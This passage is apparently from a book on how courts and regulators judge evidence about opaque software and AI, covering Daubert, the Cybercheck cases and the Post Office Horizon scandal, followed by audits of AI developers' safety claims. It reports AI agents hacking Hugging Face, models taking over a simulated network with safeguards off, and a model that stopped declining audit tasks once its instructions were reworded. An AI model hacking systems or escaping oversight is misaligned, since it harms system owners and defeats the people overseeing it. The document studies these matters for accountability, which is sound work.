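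A zero-knowledge proof would have to state what the attack breaks and what resources it requires, which might itself tell attackers where to look. *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* (Bischoff) reports that Google's quantum method stayed secret for only a few days after the company announced that it existed. If this method became known as quickly, attackers could have it before most organizations had replaced their cryptography.

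The companies could at least add a random string to their full write-ups, publish a hash of them now, and release the write-ups once it is safe. That would stop them from improving their account later. A court whose case depends on the findings should also order the companies to preserve the logs of their models' work, because nobody will be able to recreate deleted logs, even when cryptographers can check the mathematics in a few years.

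## Judging expert evidence about a system the expert cannot open

The insurer's expert has run 1,000 windshield claims through version 3.2 and compared the answers with the panel's, but she has never seen the program's code or weights. The software company asks the judge to exclude her testimony, arguing that nobody can give an opinion about a program without opening it. An American judge would usually decide by examining her method, which can be sound without access to the code.

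### The tests judges apply

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court in Washington, DC, refused to let a murder defendant rely on an early lie detector. The court held that a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field before courts admit evidence based on it. New York and several other states still use this test. In New York, the judge asks whether the expert's methods are "generally accepted within the relevant scientific community" (*People v Krivak*).

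Federal judges stopped using *Frye* after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

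Two later cases clarified the test. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals at work, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given huge doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), about a burst tire, the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience instead of science and stressed that the five factors are not a checklist.

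Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear a doubtful expert and decide how much to believe.

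Under these rules, the insurer's expert can probably testify that version 3.2 wrongly refused a certain share of the test files, because she has data on that and the calculation is standard. If she also says that the program refuses claims because of the customer's neighborhood, the court may exclude that opinion under *Joiner* unless she also tested pairs of files that differed only in the address.

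### Cybercheck

Judges found Cybercheck much harder to examine. A Canadian company called Global Intelligence sold the program to police for as little as $309 a case. An investigator entered a suspect's details, and the program reported whether the suspect's "cyber profile," a bundle of email addresses, phone numbers and online accounts, had contacted a wireless device near the crime scene, sometimes years earlier. The founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the program used only public data and that no person intervened before it issued a report. He put its accuracy above 90 percent. Prosecutors told a New York court that police had used it in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 states, according to a 2024 NBC News story reposted by the AI Incident Database.

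Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) found 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use Cybercheck reports at trial. The defense didn't challenge the reports in the Ohio murder trials of Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black. Juries convicted both men, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. At Black's trial, Mosher testified that only one of about 2,900 searches had put a person in the wrong place. The prosecutor's office says detectives had independently found some of what Cybercheck found, so it is hard to tell how much the reports mattered to the juries.

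On August 2, 2020, gunmen in Akron shot into a car and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Warrants served on Sprint and Google turned up nothing that put the suspect, Phillip Mendoza, at the scene. Two years later, Cybercheck placed him there with "93.13 percent accuracy." His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the police had entered August 20 instead of August 2. Cybercheck then produced a second report that was identical except for the corrected date, with the same wireless devices, time of day and accuracy figure.

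The company stands by both reports and told Wired that a person's device can often be at one location on two dates. That is true of someone's home or workplace, but it is hard to believe of a murder scene, at the same minutes and with the same reported accuracy to two decimal places. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence two days before a hearing on whether it met the *Daubert* test. They also withdrew Cybercheck reports in three other murder cases. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, but his plea does little to show that the report was reliable, because the police had given the program his name.

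In 2023 a New York judge excluded Cybercheck because prosecutors hadn't shown that it was reliable or well accepted. Ohio judges excluded it in several murder cases because Mosher wouldn't disclose how it worked. Prosecutors appealed, and in September 2024 an Ohio appeals court held that the trial court was wrong to exclude the reports, on grounds unrelated to whether the technology works. In Texas, prosecutors dropped a report halfway through a *Daubert* hearing, before the defense could question Mosher, because nobody could find the wireless printer that the suspect's profile had supposedly contacted. The jury convicted that defendant without the report.

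Mosher also told a Colorado court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. Canadian prosecutors said he had testified in neither, and the Colorado prosecutor later dropped the charges. An Ohio prosecutor described the matter as "lost in translation." Checking an expert's past testimony takes a few phone calls, so it is a sensible first step when nobody can examine the product.

### The *Daubert* factors and a hidden system

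An outsider could have tested Cybercheck without seeing its code. For example, a police department could have asked 200 volunteers to record their phones' locations for a month, then sent Cybercheck 200 queries, half of them naming places the volunteers had never visited. At $309 each, the queries would have cost $61,800, about twice what Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation agreed to pay for a trial contract. To satisfy the testing factor, someone must run the disputed version on cases with known answers, in a test it could fail.

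A report's agreement with the detectives doesn't test the system. Investigators chose the suspect and the address, so a report that put him there mostly repeated their theory. Mosher also testified that any skilled investigator could reach the same results from public data. Others can at least check that claim, and in another Akron case the defense's experts couldn't find the social media accounts that the report cited.

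In peer review, independent specialists criticize a study, usually before a journal publishes it. They normally read a manuscript and don't run the software, so their approval covers only what the manuscript describes. Reviewers of the DNA program FST, for example, could not have criticized its hidden rule. For an undisclosed system, a useful article describes the test in enough detail for others to repeat it on the product. Mosher first testified that nobody had peer-reviewed Cybercheck, and later that the University of Saskatchewan had. When a judge ordered him to produce the study, he supplied a 47-page document that appears to be a set of instructions. The university denied any involvement in it.

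A developer's studies of its own product are harder to judge than fake ones. The developer knows the system best and is often the only one allowed to run it, and an honest in-house study is real evidence. When *Daubert* went back to the federal appeals court in California, the judges gave more credit to research done independently of a lawsuit. An in-house study still needs the outside confirmation that PCAST wanted for forensic methods, so a judge should ask whether the developer's license lets outsiders test the product and publish bad results. Ten favorable papers by the same company's staff may share one mistake, so a single study by an unconnected laboratory can be worth more than all of them.

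Calculating an error rate requires a count of errors. If Cybercheck's 93.13 percent was a measured rate, measuring it to two decimal places would have taken nearly 100 million searches with known answers, but Mosher testified to about 24,000 searches in all. If the figure was instead a score the software calculated for each report, someone needed to check that about 93 in 100 reports with scores near 93 were right. Mosher's count of one mistake in 2,900 searches, like the FBI's count of one fingerprint error in 11 million cases, includes only mistakes that came to light. An Ohio official had told the company that an email provider had no record of an address in one report, and an investigator in Mississippi called its information on a missing child "completely false."

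For the standards factor, the developer needs written limits on use, such as the limits on how complex a mixture DNA analysts can interpret with their software. There should also be a record that lets someone else repeat the analysis. Cybercheck kept only the data it classed as relevant. Mosher said that storing everything it searched would take zettabytes (trillions of gigabytes), but the defense needed only the few items that tied an email address to Mendoza and his profile to a router. Running every case through the same automated steps does not by itself provide a standard, because those steps did not catch the mistyped date.

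General acceptance has to come from people able to find a system's faults. Mosher testified that 345 law enforcement agencies had used Cybercheck, which is evidence of successful marketing rather than of reliability. The developer of an undisclosed neural network will also say that scientists everywhere accept neural networks, which is true but doesn't show whether this one can recognize a fraudulent insurance claim.

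A hidden system doesn't have to satisfy every factor. If an independent laboratory tests it thoroughly on cases like the one in court, a judge could reasonably admit the results even though no journal has published anything about it. Admitting results from an untested system is much harder to defend, since no number of articles or customers makes up for the absence of a test.

### Experts who use AI themselves

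An expert may rely on an undisclosed AI system to form an opinion about something other than the system. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a trust in New York, a damages expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He couldn't remember what he had asked it or say which sources it had used. The judge asked Copilot the same question several times and got a slightly different amount each time, between about $948,000 and $951,000. Differences that small might not matter in a rough check, but without the expert's prompt, nobody could tell whether he had asked the right question.

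A memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) pairs *Weber* with *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), in which a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert who had valued patents with two commercial tools. He couldn't explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other but misused it by giving all its inputs equal weight without a reason.

In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut treated prompts as part of an expert's method. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* describes the case, in which an environmental group, the Conservation Law Foundation, is suing Shell. The group's expert and her research assistant had used generative AI to narrow down a large set of documents. The group said that she had used only search terms and that it had handed them all over, but the assistant's statement mentioned "prompts." The judge ordered the group to disclose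 any other prompts or confirm, after a diligent search, that none existed. The order doesn't cover every answer the AI gave, and it was on hold in July while the district judge considered an objection.

The magistrate judge's reasoning seems right. In Liu and Yang's experiments, an AI model declined most of its audit tasks, but declined none after one paragraph was added to its instructions. A lawyer who can't see the instructions therefore can't tell whether an expert's result came from the evidence or from how the expert phrased the question. The insurer's expert should save her prompts from the first day, along with the name and version of any model she uses.

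### Output that arrives without an expert

Rule 702 covers witnesses, so it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a program's output through an employee who only ran the program, or with a certificate and no witness. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to catch a mail thief, and it led to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how it worked, but she had tested it once by mailing it to her brother. A federal appeals court accepted that under the much lower standard for authenticating evidence. One test is very little, though AirTags have millions of users who notice when the devices go wrong.

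Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same opinion from a witness would have had to meet them. It exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

More than 70 written comments followed, and most commenters thought the term too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, read literally, the term covers a computer printout. According to the law firm Proskauer, trial lawyers worried about location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day, and others feared that only rich litigants could afford the necessary experts. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the rule, thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the problem was speculative. Another objection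 was that the rule might encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, replied that "the status quo already allows this."

The Advisory Committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new draft, a party offering AI output must ordinarily have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in "exceptional circumstances." The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

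The committee's draft explanatory note would have judges ask whether the training data represents the population in the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to the system. Cybercheck would have done badly on all three questions. Under the note, when nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should in most cases exclude them, but the party offering them can overcome this with an expert who describes the training and validation studies that show a low error rate. This compromise is sensible because the note would otherwise bar results from nearly every neural network, however accurate.

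On May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to send the new draft forward, and its parent body, the Standing Committee, took it no further in June. Technology experts and lawyers were due to discuss the draft at a conference on October 15. Their questions included whether the country needs the rule at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a paper from a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers. The project now looks close to being abandoned. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, published this autumn, reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

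Until then, a party facing AI output without an expert can argue that Rule 702 applies to an opinion even when a machine produced it. The party should make that argument before trial, which the defense in the two Ohio convictions did not do.

### England and the Post Office

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors to show that the computer was working, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 after the Law Commission advised that it had become impractical for complex systems.

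At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, accounting software from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm, in its branches. When Horizon showed shortfalls, the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. More than 900 people were convicted of theft, false accounting and similar offenses, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought. In 2010 Seema Misra went to prison after being convicted of stealing about £74,000. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways in which Horizon might have gone wrong, but he lacked the records that might have shown whether any of them had happened, and suggestions alone weren't enough to overcome the presumption.

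Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, which told its support staff how to deal with recurring faults in Horizon, and thousands of tickets on individual incidents. When more than 500 subpostmasters sued, the Post Office at first played down the log's relevance and argued that it belonged to Fujitsu. Once the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, could read the log and the tickets, he found many bugs. Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. He ruled in December 2019 that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs could cause, and had caused, shortfalls in branch accounts.

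The Post Office's expert used statistics to argue that bugs were far too rare to explain the claimants' losses, and the judge rejected his calculation. Even a correct figure for all branches would have been misleading, because the claimants weren't a random sample. A fault that affects one monthly account in 10,000 may cause a large share of the losses that honest people can't explain.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cleared most of the remaining subpostmasters by statute in 2024. Neither changed the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it in criminal cases. The consultation closed that April without committing the government to a replacement. It is difficult to write a rule that would expose another faulty system like Horizon without requiring prosecutors to prove how every phone and breathalyzer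 works.

In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists suggested a good two-stage way to assess such evidence. A party relying on a computer system would first disclose records of its known faults, changes and audits, which a competent developer keeps anyway. The party would have to prove the system's reliability in full only if those records gave cause for concern. For an undisclosed AI system, the first stage would take little work and would not reveal the model's weights, and a developer with no such records would have to explain why.

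### When the holder caused the gap

Strict standards for experts can also protect the company hiding the system. The software company could refuse to hand over its logs and then ask the judge to exclude the insurer's expert because she lacks "sufficient facts or data." Without her, the insurer would probably lose before trial. A claimant with less money is even worse off, because even query access costs money and expert time.

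Judges usually justify excluding speculative expert testimony by saying that courts should not rely on guesswork, however sympathetic the claimant. That reasoning was fair in *Daubert* because neither side had proof that the drug caused birth defects, but it is much weaker when the party seeking exclusion has the missing evidence.

Still, accepting weaker evidence from claimants would be a mistake. Rule 702 applies equally to plaintiffs and prosecutors, so a judge who relaxed it for the insurer would find it harder to keep out evidence from another tool like Cybercheck. It is better to settle access to the system before assessing the reliability of the evidence. Ifrah Law's *Robocop Finds His Man*, an article on the New Jersey robbery case *State v. Arteaga*, argues that without disclosure of the method, a reliability hearing is "a one-sided dress rehearsal for trial." The appeals court in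 that case ordered prosecutors to hand over details of the facial recognition software that had led police to the defendant.

If the holder refuses a safe form of access, the judge can bar it from arguing that the expert should have had more access. The software company could still attack the insurer's choice of files or its panel of adjusters, but it couldn't object that the expert never saw the logs. *Kumho Tire* leaves room for this because it lets judges adapt the factors to the case. The expert has to limit her opinion to what her access supports.

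Some claimants will still lose. If an undisclosed program refuses a man a loan, and he has only that one decision and no permission to run the program again, an expert has nothing to test. He needs disclosure or a presumption in his favor, and relaxing the rules on expert evidence would give him neither.

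## Auditing what developers say about safety

The insurer's expert could query version 3.2 and check it against 1,000 old files. Someone who doubts a leading AI developer's statement that its newest model is safe may be unable to do either. The model may run only inside the company, and the statement usually concerns a disaster that hasn't happened, so there are no past cases to count.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, was low as of July 15. The models it covers include "Model 2," which only Anthropic could use. The argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, which makes it easier to check than most corporate safety statements.

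The eight claims need different evidence. Testers can look for the "strong covert capabilities" that Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have. Reviewers can check logs to see whether the company monitors its models' work as it says. The claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" means that the company has thought of every important way things could go wrong. No test can confirm that, though a reviewer can refute it by naming a danger the company missed. A regulator should sort the claims by the kind of evidence they need before demanding any.

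### What regulators can demand

The European Commission has the strongest powers to examine a model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, plus anything else needed to judge whether it complies. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. They can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, without the strict conditions Article 74(13) sets for national authorities. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

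Under the EU AI Act, a developer that refuses a request or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't presume that the model is unsafe, so a rich developer could in theory pay the fine and leave the model's safety unresolved. These powers are only four months old, and it is not yet clear how strictly the AI Office will use them. A bigger weakness is that the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a prototype that only employees use.

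California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that developers use internally. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. When they release a model, they must also describe their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

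SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban is weaker than the FTC's substantiation rule because the California attorney general has to show that the statement was false or misleading.

The exemption matters because companies can be wrong about their own safeguards without knowing it. According to a cybersecurity blogger's reading, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A sincere mistake like this is probably not a violation,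 but an investigator would need to ask how often the company had checked that the classifier was working, given how long the gap lasted.

Investigators should also compare a company's published reports with the unpublished versions. The public version of Anthropic's August report said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, had read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording sounds more certain than the private wording, but the difference is probably too small to violate SB 53, particularly since Anthropic thought its estimate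 was more likely too high than too low. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted material for five years, so an investigator should be able to make the same comparison.

A developer must also tell the truth about whether it follows its published framework, but that duty depends on what the framework promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic can hardly violate the framework by how it uses a model internally.

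New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Congress could override both state laws. Mowshowitz writes that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have displaced much state law.

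The FTC has opened its own inquiry. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and had demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

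If the FTC brings a case, it can ask what evidence a company had for its promises to customers, as it did with Workado. That approach works best for a claim on a subscription page, such as "Claude is safe for your children" (an invented example). A 186-page risk report is harder to treat as advertising because few customers will ever open it. Securities law may fit the report better, since Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and US law makes a company liable for material misstatements in its registration statement, even unintentional ones.

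### Three reviews and their terms

Most of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from reviews that developers agreed to, so the terms of those agreements matter as much as the findings.

| Review | Question | What the reviewers had | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Does the report justify its conclusion about misalignment? | The internal version of the report | METR took no payment |
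| METR and Redwood Research on an OpenAI security incident, August 2026 | How did OpenAI's AI agents behave, reason and work together? | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff | The reviewers took no payment |
| UK AI Security Institute on two OpenAI models, December 2026 | Can the models take over a simulated company network? | The models, with their safeguards switched off | The British government, which runs the institute |

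Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report alone and call their work "relatively lightweight." Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

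A finding that relies on a model's limited capabilities soon goes out of date. This one applies to July 15, and Anthropic has released more capable models since then, so a judge shouldn't cite it as evidence about a model from November.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. A published review that criticizes the company holding the veto is fairly credible, but favorable reviews published under the same terms deserve more suspicion. Suppose a developer arranges ten reviews, six favorable and four critical, and blocks three of the critical ones. Of the seven published reviews, 86 percent are favorable, compared with 60 percent of all ten. A reader should ask how many reviews the developer has ever blocked.

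For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got far more access than before but could publish far less of what it saw. Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

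Under the same terms, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A court relying on that opinion would have to take much of it on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might reach a different conclusion from the same material. The court should therefore appoint one under a protective order.

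The OpenAI review concerned a July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms under which Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked with METR. OpenAI provided transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which is unusually good access. But the agreement excluded several questions that a court would probably ask, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went and whether the company investigated it properly.

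OpenAI also limited the scope to July 7 to 13, and nearly all the data came from those days. In a later presentation, it said related activity had begun in May and continued after July 13. The transcripts are strong evidence of what they record, but they can't show that something never happened outside those days.

The model mainly involved was an internal prototype. The reviewers couldn't query it, and neither can anyone else outside OpenAI, so outsiders can't check the reviewers' account by running the model. OpenAI wrote its own report, drawing partly on the investigation. Greenblatt notes that the reviewers didn't see that report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it. A lawyer would therefore be wrong to say that METR and Redwood "audited OpenAI's account."

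The UK AI Security Institute tested the models directly, and its report shows how to state the conditions of a test. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The network was hardened, and the testers had not planted a way in. The institute also reports that the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

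Each of these conditions changes what the result can prove. Because the safeguards were off, the test measured what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. The lack of defenders and the setup error both made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. Neither supports a developer's claim that the models cannot compromise a hardened network at all, since the institute watched them do it, but the developer could fairly ask for a rerun without the error. An auditor should also ask which runs counted as "completed", because the success rate would be lower if it included any that stopped early for reasons related to the model.

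An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network. A developer could truthfully have reported that result as evidence of safety, but it would have provided no information about the next model.

### Levels of assurance

These reviews differ so much that a judge learns very little from the word "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to fix this. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust from the company.

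| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some internal information | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least; partial access to the system's workings, unredacted safety documents, interviews with staff | Problems in areas nobody sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
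| 3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to every model, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; inspection of hardware, surprise visits, several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most in practice. At level 1, an auditor may write that "within our three-week evaluation" it found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, checks that the company followed its release rules, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal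 for leading developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested enough.

By this measure, METR's October review falls below level 1, because METR did not interact with a model. The UK institute had good access to two models but tested only one ability, and its test wasn't meant to cover how OpenAI runs its business. A company shouldn't describe either evaluation as an outside audit of its safety, though these limits don't make the work bad.

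The levels describe how much an auditor can see, but nobody has measured how often audits at each level reach the right answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about this that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. When the measuring method is unreliable, deeper access may only let an auditor see a bad measurement in more detail. Level 2 is still well suited to narrower claims, such as "we ran these tests before release and the model failed them."

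Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite accounting standards as precedent. But a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, without concluding that the accounts are false. AI auditors should do the same and report exactly what the company withheld, so that the judge or regulator can decide what to infer.

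### Reading an audit report

A judge or regulator who receives a report on a model's safety can go through these questions in an hour or two.

1. Which version does the report cover, on what date, and has the developer changed or replaced it since?
2. Who chose the questions and the period under review?
3. Which facts did the reviewers check for themselves, and which did the company tell them?
4. Were the safeguards on or off, what help did the model get, and what did the testers make easier or harder than real life?
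5. How many runs did the testers start, and how many did they count?
6. If the testers found nothing, how skilled were they, how long did they try, and would they have found a fault planted on purpose?
7. Could the developer block or cut the report, and does the report say whether it did?
8. Who paid, and did the reviewers receive anything else of value, such as free use of the models?
9. Does the evidence cited for each conclusion actually support it?
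10. What change would make the conclusion out of date?

The question about cited evidence takes the longest to answer, and it will matter more as auditors use AI to draft their reports. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For some reports, the model could draw on evidence from inside a second model that had processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo secretly replaced this evidence with internal evidence from a different case.

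The reports cited about ten pieces of evidence each in both conditions, compared with about four when the auditor had only ordinary notes on the passage. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports with mismatched evidence as mostly correct about the policy but seriously flawed in their use of evidence. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A larger model might have noticed the mismatch, but a long list of citations still isn't a sign of quality. A reader short of time can pick the three most important conclusions and check all the evidence cited for them.

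### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to let outside evaluators work among their staff, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence includes owning no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic gave up its veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

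Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and that the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges says an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

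Access is the strongest objection to comparing AI auditors with bank supervisors. A bank can't evict its supervisors, because their authority comes from a statute. An AI auditor's terms of access can depend heavily on the companies it audits, as METR's earlier work shows. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and a company could have left without the public learning of it. METR didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

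The social ties are a concern, but METR's published work doesn't read like a captured reviewer's. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version in response. The October and November reviews were also critical.

METR also takes no money for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That access is very valuable, because an evaluator that offended every company with secret weights would have much less to evaluate. METR lists 15 evaluations of AI models since 2023, and developers were partners in 12. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

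Outside reviewers don't depend on a developer's goodwill, but they may never learn which questions to ask. Nobody who only queried Anthropic's products could have found out how the private version of its August report differed from the public one. Embedded reviewers are therefore better witnesses to what a company did, such as whether it ran a test before release or ignored a warning. On what a model can do, a court should prefer an outside body that controls its own tests and doesn't need the developer's future goodwill. The UK institute comes closer to this than METR, though it too needs a developer's cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off.

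Cotra proposes publishing the evidence itself, so that people outside the company and its chosen reviewers can argue about it. That would be best for the science, but some of the material would help attackers or competitors, so not all of it can be published. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a redacted report and give the full one to their boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator who receives a heavily redacted review should ask for the full text before paying for a new audit, and then interview the reviewers without the company present.

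## What patent offices demand before they accept a claim

An AI developer can usually end an outside review by withdrawing access, but a patent applicant who stops cooperating gives up the patent. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the filing date. In exchange, the applicant must explain the invention in writing. The patent office publishes the explanation, so anyone can learn from it immediately and use the invention once the patent expires.

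A patent application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. US lawyers call this requirement enablement, and Europeans call it sufficiency of disclosure. The explanation must be in the application on the filing date, because applicants may not add new technical content later. The FTC's substantiation rule similarly requires advertisers to have evidence for a claim before they make it.

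### How much a patent must teach

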